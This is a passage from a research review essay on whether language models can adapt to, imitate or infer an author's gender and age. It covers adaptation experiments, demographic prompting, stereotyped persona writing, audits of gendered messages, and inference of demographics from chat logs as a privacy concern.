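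Part of the conflict comes from what the gender-adapted models are compared with. They usually beat models with no extra training, but so did models given extra training on the same reviews without labels. The formula's weights also show little difference between the two methods. For sentiment, the estimated gain is 1.0 point from word-level gender adaptation and 0.8 from plain extra training. For topics, the estimates are 0.6 and 0.5. These differences of 0.1 to 0.2 points are far smaller than the formula's typical error, so "negligible" describes the effect of the labels better than "generally leads to gains".

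An earlier version of the paper, *On the Limitations of Sociodemographic Adaptation with Transformers* (2022), made a weaker claim. According to its abstract, adaptation improves results, but the gains do not always come solely from sociodemographic knowledge. The multilingual scores in the two versions are nearly identical, so the later version's firmer wording doesn't reflect a change in those results.

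### Did the models learn the difference at all?

Hung and colleagues plotted reviews as points in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep texts with similar vectors close together. Adapting multilingual BERT for gender separated the reviews by language, not by the author's gender. For the Danish and German models, the plots looked much the same before and after adaptation.

The plots are weak evidence because BERT represents each text with 768 numbers, and a two-dimensional plot mostly shows the largest patterns among them. A probe can find a gender direction that would not be visible in such a plot.

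Testing how well the models predict the author's group is a more direct check. Hung and colleagues fine-tuned each model to predict gender or age, which should have been easiest for models already trained to do so. On the reviews used for the sentiment task, multilingual BERT reached an F1 of 62.5 for age after plain extra training on masked words, but only 60.5 and 60.0 after the two kinds of age adaptation, which had trained it to predict age.

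So the experiment doesn't settle whether knowing how younger and older people write would help a model judge sentiment. The training may have failed to add that knowledge, BERT may already have learned most of what the reviews could teach, or a single review may contain too little evidence about its author. The gender scores were mostly between 60 and 64, and guessing gives about 50, which suggests that reviews do contain little evidence about their authors.

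Another difference is that Hovy's system received each reviewer's gender or age group at test time and used it to choose the matching classifier, while Hung and colleagues' models received only the review. A reviewer's known age can add information that the review doesn't reveal, whereas adaptation can only help a model make better use of the review. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, even leaving aside the difference in technology.

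### Giving BERT the author's group

Guda, Garimella and Chhaya (2021), in *EMPATHBERT*, gave BERT the writer's details directly. They used about 1,900 reactions that 403 people had written to news articles, with each reaction labeled for empathy and distress. In one version, they attached the writer's gender, age group, education and income to BERT's vector for the text before the final classification.

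In Guda and colleagues' experiments, the models without demographics did best overall, although the paper presents the results as showing the importance of demographics. For empathy, BERT fine-tuned on the text alone reached an F1 of 67.1. Adding the four demographic attributes lowered it to 66.0, or to 66.4 when a small extra network processed them first. For distress, adding the attributes raised F1 from 67.6 to 68.2, but training one model on both empathy and distress without demographics raised it to 69.2.

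Another of their experiments seems to support training separate models for women and men. They trained BERT on similar amounts of text from women only, men only, or an equal mixture. For empathy, accuracy on women's responses was 64.6% after training on women's responses, 62.2% after training on the mixture and 60.4% after training on men's. Results on men's responses were likewise best after training on men's responses, though by a smaller margin.

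Training on other text by the same writers could produce the same pattern, as it could have in Go and Falenska's parsing experiments. Each person responded to five articles, and Guda and colleagues don't mention keeping each person's responses together when they split the data.

Even if the pattern is real, training separate models for women and men gave worse results here. A single BERT model trained on everyone's responses predicted empathy correctly 66.1% of the time for women and 69.4% for men, compared with 64.6% and 64.7% for the models trained only on their own group. Having fewer training examples hurt accuracy more than the similarity within each group helped.

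### Learning from a person's earlier writing

A model can also use a person's earlier writing instead of their gender or age group. Soni, Matero and colleagues (*Human Language Modeling*, 2022) built such a model, HaRT, on top of GPT-2. They trained it on posts by 96,000 Facebook and Twitter users, each with at least 50 posts and 1,000 words.

HaRT processes a person's posts in order of time, in blocks of 1,024 tokens. After each block it updates a vector that summarizes the author so far, called the user state:

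Uᵢ = tanh(W_U Uᵢ₋₁ + W_H Hᵢ)

Uᵢ₋₁ is the summary before block i, and Hᵢ contains the vectors that the network's eleventh layer computed for the block. The matrices W_U and W_H, which HaRT learns in training, determine how much of the old summary to keep and what to add from the new text. The tanh function keeps every entry of the result between −1 and 1. When HaRT processes the next block, its second layer uses this summary to determine which words influence one another. This method doesn't require the author's gender or age, though the summary may reflect both.

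In *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models*, Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with using group information. They also built GRIT, a version of HaRT that learns to predict words and, at the same time, either the author's age or their score for the personality trait openness.

On new social media posts, HaRT had a perplexity of 28.2, compared with 36.4 for a GPT-2 trained on the same kind of posts without author histories. This relative improvement is much larger than the one Welch and colleagues got from gender or age. GRIT did worse than HaRT, at 31.8 with age and 30.3 with openness, so training the model to also predict an attribute did not help it predict words.

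In the 2022 study, the ordinary GPT-2 learned from one message at a time, while HaRT could also use the same person's earlier messages. Those messages can contain details that recur later, such as the person's football team, children's names and favorite abbreviations. HaRT's lower perplexity may therefore come partly from having more text and from continuing topics, rather than from a better picture of the person's style. A GPT-2 that received the same earlier messages as ordinary text would be a fairer comparison.

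The 2024 comparison also covered three classification tasks. In one, stance detection, models judged whether a tweet supported or opposed a target such as the legalization of abortion. The other two used US Trustpilot reviews. The table shows F1 scores. The adapted BERT is Hung and colleagues' model, which they trained on blogs.

| Model | Author information | Stance | Topic, under 35 | Topic, over 45 | Guessing age group |
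|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, social media | none | 68.6 | 69.8 | 65.4 | 63.9 |
| BERT, adapted for age | group | not tested | 69.3 | 65.0 | 64.1 |
| HaRT | individual | 71.1 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 64.3 |
| GRIT, age | both | 70.8 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 |

HaRT's largest gain, 2.5 points, was on stance, the only one of these tasks for which some authors' earlier posts were available, but Soni and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between HaRT and the ordinary GPT-2 on any of the tasks. Someone's old tweets would plausibly help in interpreting a new one about abortion. On the reviews, where HaRT had no history to use, its scores were practically the same as GPT-2's.

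The adapted BERT did better than a BERT with plain extra training on the same blogs, by 0.4 to 0.9 points at identifying topics and 2.2 points at predicting the age group. These figures are only for American reviews, where age adaptation had done comparatively well earlier. Averaged over the five countries, the monolingual models adapted on reviews had done worse than those with plain extra training.

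### Where group information did help

Training on author attributes clearly helped models estimate an author's age and openness from many posts. For Facebook users' ages, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.839 with GPT-2, 0.868 with HaRT and 0.890 with the version of GRIT trained on age. For openness, the correlations were 0.521, 0.619 and 0.658. GRIT's gains over HaRT were statistically significant.

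The improvement was larger for ages that HaRT predicted poorly. Among people under 18, the correlation rose from 0.223 to 0.394, and among those over 45 it rose from 0.106 to 0.205. The extra training narrowed the differences between age groups, but a correlation of 0.2 is still weak, and only 248 of the 5,000 test users were over 45.

The improvement may come from training on any stable trait of the author, not age specifically, because such training might lead the model to build a better summary of a person's posts. The version of GRIT trained first on openness, and only later to estimate age, reached a correlation of 0.884, not significantly different from the 0.890 of the version trained on age from the start. Among under-18s, its score was 0.393, almost identical to the other version's.

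*Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (2025) later tested which of HaRT's vectors are most useful for psychological tasks. Word and document vectors influenced by the user state gave the best results for outcomes averaged over documents or over a whole person. So the user's history seems most useful when a model combines it with the current text.

### Groups or individuals?

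*Large Human Language Models* (2023) argues that models should treat people as more than members of groups, because people belong to several groups at once and fit each to a different degree. It also argues that age brackets have arbitrary boundaries. The Trustpilot experiments, for example, leave out everyone from 35 to 45 and put a 46-year-old and an 80-year-old in the same group.

One result seems to contradict this argument. Welch and colleagues compared group and personal embeddings for 100 Reddit users who had each written an average of 3.2 million tokens. General embeddings gave a perplexity of 63.94, group embeddings 61.80 and personal embeddings 61.69. Millions of words by the same person therefore improved the model barely more than a few facts about them did.

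But each set of personal embeddings could learn from only one person's text, while the group embeddings could learn from thousands of people's. HaRT avoids this problem because all its users share one network, which learns from everyone's posts how a person's earlier posts predict the next one. The network can then make predictions for someone whose posts it wasn't trained on, given that person's earlier posts.

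Group information has an advantage when a new user has written nothing yet, the case for which Welch and colleagues designed their method, but the evidence suggests that the advantage is small. Using gender or age information lowered perplexity by about 2% in their cleanest test, and the BERT experiments found no reliable benefit from group labels on sentiment or topics. All of these models are much smaller than current chat models, which can use a long history of someone's messages, or a description of the person in the prompt, without special training.

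## Can a prompt make a model judge or write like a given group?

The simplest way to tell a chat model about a person is demographic prompting, which puts the information in the prompt, for example "Answer as a 60-year-old woman would". It needs no extra training and no earlier writing by the person, so researchers have used it to simulate survey respondents and annotators (people who label texts for training and testing AI systems). A prompt can ask the model to judge a text as a member of the group would, or to write as one. Writing a message to a woman or a pensioner is a different task, because the prompt then describes the reader instead of the writer.

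### Judging a text as a group would

Annotators often disagree about whether a comment is offensive, and their judgments vary partly with their backgrounds. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether describing the annotator helps a model predict the label. They used 17 models that predate today's chat models, including OpenAI's InstructGPT and Meta's OPT-IML. The models judged toxicity, hate speech, sentiment or the author's stance on an issue in texts from seven datasets. A typical prompt asked how a person of gender "Female", race "White", age "25 - 34" and a given education and political leaning would rate a comment.

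These profiles changed the models' answers. Beck and colleagues tested each text with five profiles and compared the majority answer with the answer given without a profile. A small model called Dolly changed the most, with different labels for more than 80% of the texts. But no text changed its label in all 17 models, so the changes depended heavily on the model.

Accuracy improved much less. For two of the collections, the researchers knew each annotator's real profile. Adding it to the prompt raised InstructGPT's accuracy at predicting that person's label from 43% to 44% for toxicity and from 34% to 37% for sentiment. OPT-IML gained three and four points, and both models were still wrong more than half the time.

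The other five collections had no annotator profiles, so Beck and colleagues used the toxicity annotators' profiles instead. Accuracy against the agreed label still rose in some cases, from 76% to 79% for InstructGPT on news comments and from 80% to 85% for OPT-IML on hate speech. Knowledge of the annotators can't explain these gains, because the profiles belonged to other people. A majority vote over five slightly different prompts may be more reliable than a single answer. Repeating the vote with five prompts that differed only in irrelevant ways would have tested this. On news articles about global warming, the profiles lowered both models' accuracy at detecting stance.

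The results were also not robust. With the same profile, paraphrasing the instruction changed up to 35% of OPT-IML's labels. On the toxicity texts, switching the profile from "female" to "male" had less effect than switching models.

In *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas*, Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues (2025) looked at gender and age separately. They used 7,958 tweets, each labeled as sexist or not by one woman and one man from each of three age groups. They then measured how well five chat models agreed with each group, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Without a persona, all five models agreed more with women than with men. The table shows the results when they told GPT-4 to be female or male.

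| Persona in the prompt | Agreement with women | Agreement with men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.365 | 0.325 |
| Female | 0.401 | 0.360 |
| Male | 0.372 | 0.336 |

The female persona raised agreement with women and men by almost the same amount, and it raised agreement with men more than the male persona did. Similarly, telling GPT-4 that it was over 45 brought it closer to annotators aged 18 to 22 than telling it that it was 18 to 22. The personas seem to have changed how GPT-4 judged sexism in general. In GPT-4o, every age persona lowered agreement with the age group it named.

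There was also little difference between the annotators' groups for the models to reproduce. Women labeled 45.9% of the tweets sexist and men 45.2%, a difference that was not significant. The youngest group labeled 43.6% sexist, and the two older groups each labeled about 46.5%. Annotators disagreed a lot about individual tweets, but their gender and age explained little of that disagreement.

### The group or the individual annotator?

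A prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether training could supply knowledge the model lacks. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 labels from 2,614 American annotators and trained Llama 3 8B to predict each annotator's labels. One version of the model received only the text. The others also received the annotator's demographics (gender, age, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

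On new texts labeled by annotators from the training data, the four attributes improved the F1 score on all five tasks. The identification number improved it much more, and adding the attributes to the number brought no substantial further gain. In a second test, on annotators who were not in the training data, the attributes barely helped. A new annotator's number could not help, because it was not in the training data. But if the model had learned how older women tend to rate comments, for example, the attributes should have improved its predictions for a new annotator who was an older woman.

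Orlikowski and colleagues explain the contradiction by looking at how common each profile was. If the data contain only one Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, his profile identifies him, and the model can learn his personal habits from it. The model can't do this when dozens of annotators share a profile. The attributes helped most with people whose profile was unique and brought no consistent gain for people with common profiles. So the model had mostly learned to recognize individuals, which is also a risk when a probe's training and test texts share authors.

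An improvement from adding gender and age to the input is therefore evidence of knowledge about women, men or age groups only if the test uses annotators who weren't in the training data. Group patterns may still exist, but detecting a weak one might take far more annotators than these collections have.

### Shifts with no real difference behind them

A prompt could also fail by exaggerating. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) checked for this in 12 open chat models and 11 pretrained models from the same families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used three of Orlikowski and colleagues' tasks, in which annotators rated offensiveness, politeness or intimacy on a five-point scale.

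Instead of comparing averages, they compared the whole spread of ratings:

s = 1 − (1/4) Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, summed over k = 1 to 4

Pₖ is the share of the model's probability on ratings up to point k, and Qₖ is the share of the group's ratings up to that point. The score s is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they are entirely at opposite ends of the scale.

In one example, four women and four men rated a Reddit comment that told men to stop deciding what women can do with their bodies. All the men chose the second or third point on the scale. Two women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle point and one chose "very offensive". The two groups had the same average rating, but the women disagreed far more among themselves. A large Llama model told to judge as a woman put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the upper half of the scale. The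 sum is 1.30, so s is about 0.67. For the male profile, s was 0.91.

The next table compares each gender's real difference from the average rating with the shift that the profile caused in the chat models. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Men: real difference | Men: shift from profile | Women: real difference | Women: shift from profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.003 | +0.039 |
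| Politeness | +0.005 | +0.020 | +0.001 | +0.009 |
| Intimacy | −0.018 | −0.005 | +0.011 | +0.009 |

Women's offensiveness ratings were almost exactly average, but the female profile made the chat models rate comments as more offensive. This moved the models' ratings away from women's ratings, lowering s by 0.035. The profile apparently activated an expectation that women take offense more easily. The female profile shifted intimacy ratings by about the right amount. No age bracket had a reliable effect in the chat models.

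The pretrained models' ratings came closer to those of every group when the models were given that group's profile. Occhipinti and colleagues found that this gain depended mainly on whether the profile moved the ratings closer to people's ratings in general. Without profiles, the models underrated politeness, at 0.38 on average compared with 0.58 for people, so a profile that raised the ratings improved the match with almost any group. Only five of the 11 profiles moved politeness ratings in the direction in which the named group really differed.

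Larger chat models matched people's ratings better overall, but model size was unrelated to how much a profile helped (the correlation was 0.016 across all 23 models). Scaling up seems to make models better at interpreting the text, but not at predicting how groups differ.

### Writing as a member of a group

A model's judgments are easier to compare with real people's than its writing is, because the model and the people choose from the same few labels. A fair test of writing would compare texts the model writes as a woman, a man, a teenager or a pensioner with texts on the same subject by real members of each group. Few such comparisons exist for gender and age, and the best-known measures of stereotyped writing use other methods.

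In *Marked Personas* (2023), Myra Cheng, Esin Durmus and Dan Jurafsky introduced a method for finding stereotypes in what models write. They had models describe imagined people from various groups, then looked for words that were significantly more common in descriptions of, say, women than in descriptions of men. Because the method doesn't rely on a list of offensive words, it also finds flattering stereotypes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used more racial stereotypes than people given the same prompts.

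In *CoMPosT* (2023), Cheng, Tiziano Piccardi and Diyi Yang proposed a measure of caricature. Suppose a model writes a comment about recycling as a pensioner. The measure compares it with two other comments by the model, one about recycling as an unspecified person and one as a pensioner on no particular topic. The first comment counts as a caricature if a classifier can distinguish it from the unspecified person's and it resembles the general pensioner comment more than the unspecified person's. With GPT-4, they found caricature especially likely for political and marginalized groups and for general, uncontroversial topics. Because the measure compares a model's texts only with one another, it can show that a persona influenced the text more than the topic did, but not how real pensioners would write about recycling.

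In a 2025 study, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 identities. They found that models given an identity could answer more as outsiders imagine the group than as its members describe themselves. The models' answers also varied less than the members' answers, which they call flattening. This can happen even when a model matches the group's average. For example, if half of a group's members put ten hearts in their messages and half put none, a model that always uses five has the right average but doesn't write like any of the members. Changing the prompts and settings reduced both problems but didn't remove them.

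Current models still perform gender recognizably when given very short instructions. In *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), 1,060 Americans each had five three-minute chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5 in October 2026. A hidden prompt told the model to perform at one of seven levels, from 0 ("very masculine") to 6 ("very feminine"). Participants knew they were talking to an AI and rated it on the same scale afterwards.

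Average ratings rose with the prompted level of femininity, but at both ends of the scale they were closer to the middle than the prompts were. Disagreement among raters could produce this pattern even if the models didn't perform mildly. When some people rate a strongly feminine partner 6, the top of the scale, anyone who disagrees can only lower the average. Models prompted to be "neither masculine nor feminine" averaged 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint, 3. Topic also affected the ratings, as it affects guesses about human authors. Under masculine prompts, raters found chats about sports more masculine than chats about relationships.

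The transcripts suggest which cues the models used. Feminine prompts produced longer replies, with "aww", "oooh" and words like "sweetie" and "darling", while masculine prompts produced shorter, blunter ones. Participants described one Claude partner as "like a teen girl" and one Mistral partner as a "gym bro". GPT-5.5 seemed less exaggerated.

Some of the models' gender cues match the studies of human writing, in which women also used more emoticons and social words. But most of those differences were small, and nobody in the experiment rated chats by real women and men for comparison. The prompts also asked for degrees of femininity, and "very feminine" is more likely to produce a stereotype than "a woman" is. The experiment shows that people recognize the models' gender cues, but it doesn't show that the cues appear at realistic rates.

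The clearest sign that models exaggerate age differences is still Llama 2's overuse of "totally" when imitating young people, but here too there was no matching set of texts by real young people to compare it with.

### Writing to women, men, younger and older readers

A model might change its style based on the reader's group, even when the sender and purpose stay the same. Two audits from January 2026 measured this.

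*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of requests that differed only in the reader's gender, such as asking a "female" or "male" coworker to swap lunch shifts. Half of the 300 requests were for personal messages and half for political arguments. GPT-4o then compared the two texts in each pair on 19 qualities, including warmth, directness, and appeals to emotion or logic, scoring each comparison from −3 to 3. The researchers repeated each comparison with the texts in the opposite order to cancel out any preference for the one shown first.

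Across models, texts for women tended to be more affectionate, polite and emotional and to emphasize relationships, while texts for men were more direct and used logic and practical goals more. When asked to persuade a sibling to learn a language, Llama 3.3 wrote to a brother that it would be "a game-changer" for their careers and to a sister that it would be a chance for "quality time together".

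GPT-4o's verdicts on Llama 3.3's texts might have reflected these same stereotypes, so Pauli and colleagues checked them. A second judge from another company ranked the 19 differences similarly, with correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments. Human annotators also chose the texts for women as warmer, and those for men as more assertive, significantly more often than the reverse. Replacing words like "woman" with neutral ones hardly changed the pattern, so the difference is in the style and not just in the gendered words.

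These checks are better evidence of the direction of the differences than of their size. A side-by-side comparison can detect a slight difference that recurs in many pairs but that a reader of a single message might never notice. GPT-5 adapted its messages to gender significantly more than GPT-4.1 did, so newer models don't necessarily differentiate less. GPT-5 mini showed similar patterns in 15 languages other than English.

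In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) studied age as well as gender and reported how large the differences were. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote short messages for or against clean energy. The main test had 440 messages per model, one for each combination of two genders, four age groups, five American regions and 11 themes.

Islam measured how certain each message sounded:

M = (C − H) / (C + H)

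C is the number of certainty words such as "will" and "must", and H is the number of hedges such as "might" and "could". A message with two certainty words and one hedge scores 1/3. An overall persuasion index adds this score to a score for forceful verbs and a smaller score for commands. The table shows the averages by reader. The values of Cohen's d shown here correspond to Islam's test statistics.

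| Model | Certainty: women | Certainty: men | d | Index: women | Index: men | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.32 | −0.18 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Mistral Large | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

All three models used less hedging in messages to men. The difference is statistically clear but modest. Someone guessing the reader's gender from the certainty score alone would be right at most about 57% of the time. The gap in the overall index is not significant for Mistral.

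The index is also less trustworthy than the certainty score. In Islam's examples, the program seems to have counted "storms" and the "trips" in "fishing trips" as forceful verbs. The certainty score has problems too, since the program apparently counted "Shall we?" as an expression of certainty.

The largest figures in the audit concern age. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the odds that a counted word was a warm one, such as "kind" or "caring", were 6.3 times as high in messages to people over 65 as in other messages. For Mistral, they were 3.4 times as high. But these ratios come from a preliminary test with only 16 messages per model, four of them to seniors, so a single affectionate message could change them a lot. In the main test, age differences in persuasive style varied by model.

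Islam concludes that adding regions and themes amplifies the stereotypes. The preliminary test was too small to analyze style or persuasion, so that claim has no baseline on those measures. Neither audit measured whether the messages persuaded anyone.

### What example texts add

A label such as "a woman of 25" leaves out what distinguishes one 25-year-old woman from another, but samples of a person's writing include some of it. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, measured how much such samples help, using emails, news articles, blogs and Reddit posts by 400 ordinary authors. They gave six models a neutral summary of a text by one of these authors, along with five other texts by the same author, and asked for a new version of the summarized text. They also tested four of the models without the five samples.

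They then used a classifier trained on the authors' real texts to guess which author each text imitated. The table shows how often the right author was among the classifier's first five guesses, for GPT-4o's imitations and for genuine texts.

| Genre | No examples | Five examples | Genuine texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 84% | 87% | 95% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Reddit posts | 19% | 27% | 90% |
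| Blogs | 17% | 39% | 96% |

The high score for news without examples is mostly due to topic, since each journalist covers particular subjects and the summary reveals the subject. In the other genres, examples clearly helped, but most imitations of blogs and Reddit posts were still not attributed to the author they imitated. Providing up to ten examples instead of two made little difference. Choosing examples on the same topic as the new text made attribution worse, perhaps because they showed a narrower range of the author's habits.

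A written description can apparently do about as well as examples. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had Qwen 3 32B imitate 50 bloggers from the Blog Authorship Corpus and scored the results with LUAR, a network trained to give texts by the same author similar vectors. Imitations based on five example posts had a similarity of 0.508 to the author's real posts. The score was 0.502 when the model had only a style profile, which it had written from up to ten posts, and 0.484 when it had no information about the author. For comparison, posts by two different bloggers scored 0.626, and posts by the same blogger scored 0.756.

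The imitations were therefore less similar to their targets' writing than one stranger's blog is to another's. Still, LUAR could usually identify which imitations had the same target, and the imitations were slightly more similar to their target's real posts (0.497) than to another blogger's (0.459). The examples and profiles moved Qwen's style a little toward each person's, but the traits common to all its writing had a larger effect.

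A second measure gave a misleading result. Another model listed five style traits for each blogger and checked the imitations for them. Imitations based on profiles had 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' own posts had 43%. Both the profile and the checklist came from a model summarizing the same kind of posts, so an imitation could score well by showing the obvious traits more consistently than the blogger does. Such an imitation is close to a caricature of the blogger, and a test that gives it a high score would also fail to detect caricature in group personas.

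Newer models are still mostly poor at imitating individual writers. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models three Amazon reviews by each of 100 people, whose unusually consistent styles should have made them easier to imitate. Gemini 3 Pro's new reviews were close enough to pass as the same person's in 32.5% of cases. The rate was 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and zero for DeepSeek 3.2 and the two GPT-5.2 models.

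Gemini succeeded largely by copying. Under each of two prompts, one of which explicitly forbade copying, its reviews shared around 700 sentences word for word with the examples. Different reviews by the same people shared 58. Examples give a model someone's actual phrases, which a label can't do, but the model can reuse those phrases without learning to write new sentences in that person's style.

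None of these three studies tested a demographic label, so they don't directly measure how much better examples work than labels. The Blog Authorship Corpus would allow that comparison, since its two genders and three age groups make six possible labels. If Sawant's 50 bloggers were spread evenly across the six, each label would fit about eight people, and even a perfect group persona would write the same way for all eight.

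Real text also seems to help keep group differences at a realistic size. Sourati and colleagues had three models polish texts in which articles made up 8.5% of men's words and 8.0% of women's. After rewriting, the gap was still between 0.46 and 0.59 percentage points for every model and instruction. The difference was already in the drafts, so the models did not have to estimate it.

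## How well can current models guess gender and age from text?

Chat models are mostly poor at writing like a particular person, but guessing an author's gender or age is easier because they only have to choose among a few labels. They also don't need labeled examples. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Beyond Memorization*, the study that drew attention to the privacy risk of such guesses. They gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight personal details, including age, sex, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

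Some of the clues were facts rather than style. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 guesses Melbourne from a comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a way of turning that the city is known for. The researchers didn't know who the users were, so people read the comments and recorded whatever details they could work out. The models were therefore tested only on details that a human reader had already inferred, so the 85% is not a rate for Reddit users in general.

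### Chat logs without self-descriptions

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) compared a model's guesses with what users had reported about themselves. In February 2026, the researchers collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Llama 3.3 70B first removed every message it judged to contain a statement of the user's own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, such as "As a mother". The same model then guessed the gender and age bracket of 1,057 users from the remaining messages.

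For comparison, the researchers trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. It used word counts, topics and simple measures of style such as sentence length and punctuation. The table shows weighted F1, the average of the groups' F1 scores, weighted by group size.

| Attribute | Always guessing the most common group | XGBoost | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
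| Age (four brackets) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Llama was clearly better than XGBoost at guessing gender, even though XGBoost had learned from hundreds of these users and Llama from none. For age, the difference between them is small enough that it could be due to chance in a sample of this size. Llama's accuracy was 76% for gender, compared with 66% for always answering "man", and 52% for age bracket, compared with 40% for always answering "25 to 34".

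These scores are well below the 92% that Schwartz and colleagues reached for gender on Facebook, but their classifier was trained on other Facebook users, and people reveal more about themselves in status updates than in requests to fix code. Still, a newer and much larger model isn't necessarily better at guessing.

Llama was less accurate for women and older users. It recognized 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. It labeled 165 of the 360 women as men and gave no usable answer for another 14. Its accuracy for age fell steadily from 69% for users aged 18 to 24 to 35% for those aged 35 to 44, and it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right bracket. The human players in Nguyen and colleagues' Twitter game also underestimated older users' ages.

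Llama seemed to identify men from less text than women. On average, its guess became correct and stayed correct after 21.1% of a man's message history and 36.7% of a woman's. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that men reveal their gender sooner, because a program that answered "man" for everyone would identify every man from the first 5% of his messages, the smallest portion tested. The averages also leave out users for whom Llama never settled on the right answer, including about half the women. Giving Llama more text helped little with women. It recognized 46% of them from a quarter of their messages and 50% from all of them.

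### Style or leftover facts?

Zaman and Garimella attribute the successful guesses to a mixture of style and topic, but most of their evidence points to topic. Llama wrote a short reason before each guess, and the researchers sorted 600 of these reasons by theme. The reasons linked programming, Linux, networking and finance to men, and modern software and career tools to young people. The main stylistic clue to gender or age was brief or informal language, which was also linked to youth.

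A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its guess. Better evidence comes from 212 of the Indian users, who also donated their Google and YouTube histories. Llama scored 0.88 when guessing gender from their ChatGPT messages, 0.90 from their Google searches and 0.86 from the YouTube videos they had watched. A list of watched videos contains none of the user's own writing, so subject matter alone was enough for nearly the same score. All three scores are less impressive than they look, because 174 of the 212 users were men and always answering "man" would have scored about 0.74.

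Guesses of age scored 0.54 when based on ChatGPT messages, but only 0.39 when based on watched videos. Writing style could explain part of the gap, but people also tell a chatbot about their courses, jobs and children, which a list of videos reveals less directly.

The messages probably also still contained facts that hint at a user's age or gender, because the filter looked for users describing themselves and could miss a question about first-year exams or a pension. Zaman and Garimella also describe their handling of names inconsistently. They write in one place that they removed names of people and places, and in another that they used the name detector only to count disclosures. If names stayed in, the signature on a draft email could reveal the user's gender.

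The gendered endings of Portuguese are another possible source, since a Brazilian woman usually thanks someone with "obrigada" and a man with "obrigado". These endings are a matter of grammar, unlike the differences in style between women's and men's English. Zaman and Garimella don't report gender scores by country, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Researchers could separate style from content by having another model rewrite every message in the same neutral style, keeping the facts, and then having Llama guess again. If Llama's score hardly changed, that would suggest style had contributed little. Running XGBoost on only sentence length, punctuation and similar measures would show roughly how well style alone predicts gender and age.

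### What the guesses mean for privacy

Whether a model guesses gender and age from style or from subject matters little to the person whose chat log someone else holds. Companies and researchers often treat conversations as anonymous once they have removed names, contact details and explicit self-descriptions. Zaman and Garimella point out that such logs can reach researchers, courts and advertisers. Anyone with suitable hardware can download a model like Llama and use it to make the same guesses from those logs.

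Users also can't easily keep track of what they have revealed. In the unfiltered histories, Llama flagged 34.5% of 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. Only 1.5% of those were mainly about age and 0.3% about gender, while a quarter concerned jobs or education. Removing direct statements of age and gender therefore leaves many indirect clues.

How serious the exposure is depends on how the guess is used. Llama was right 76% of the time when it labeled a user a woman and 79% of the time when it labeled a user a man. That is too unreliable to establish one person's gender, but an advertiser choosing audiences among millions can profit from much less accurate guesses. Stronger models may do better. On a sample of 100 guesses for each attribute, accuracy for gender rose from 62% with the smallest of four open models to 76% with the largest, and accuracy for age rose from 38%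 to 51%.

A wrong guess can also harm someone. A woman who mostly asks about code may receive advertisements or job suggestions chosen for men, without seeing that she was labeled male. Zaman and Garimella cite the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who argue that data protection law gives people rights over the data collected from them but very little protection against what others infer from it. Zaman and Garimella measured only the guesses, so their study doesn't show how often companies act on them.

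### A 17-year-old who writes formally

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, examined a case where writing style is a misleading clue to age. Three students handwrote answers to an extra-credit question on a community-college biology exam, "What is happiness? Are you happy?" A 17-year-old male student called happiness a concept with many interpretations and said he was content with life but "unsure if I am happy". A 28-year-old woman wrote that happiness comes from within and listed the things she had, such as a roof over her head and a car. A 45-year-old man wanted season tickets for an ice hockey team. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal, and the oldest writer's was the most casual.

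Six models had to match the answers to the labels 17M, 28F and 45M, using each label once. Random guessing would get one label right on average, and all three right one time in six. In July 2026, Lee ran 1,081 sessions under several versions of the instructions and analyzed 1,075 of them.

The first two columns of figures show how often the models were right when given only the answers and labels. The third comes from a version without labels, in which the models estimated each writer's age themselves. The last shows the average confidence they stated in the version with labels.

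| Model | All answers | The 17-year-old's answer | The 17-year-old's age, no labels | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 92% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 71% | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% | 17% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 19% | 0% | 73% |
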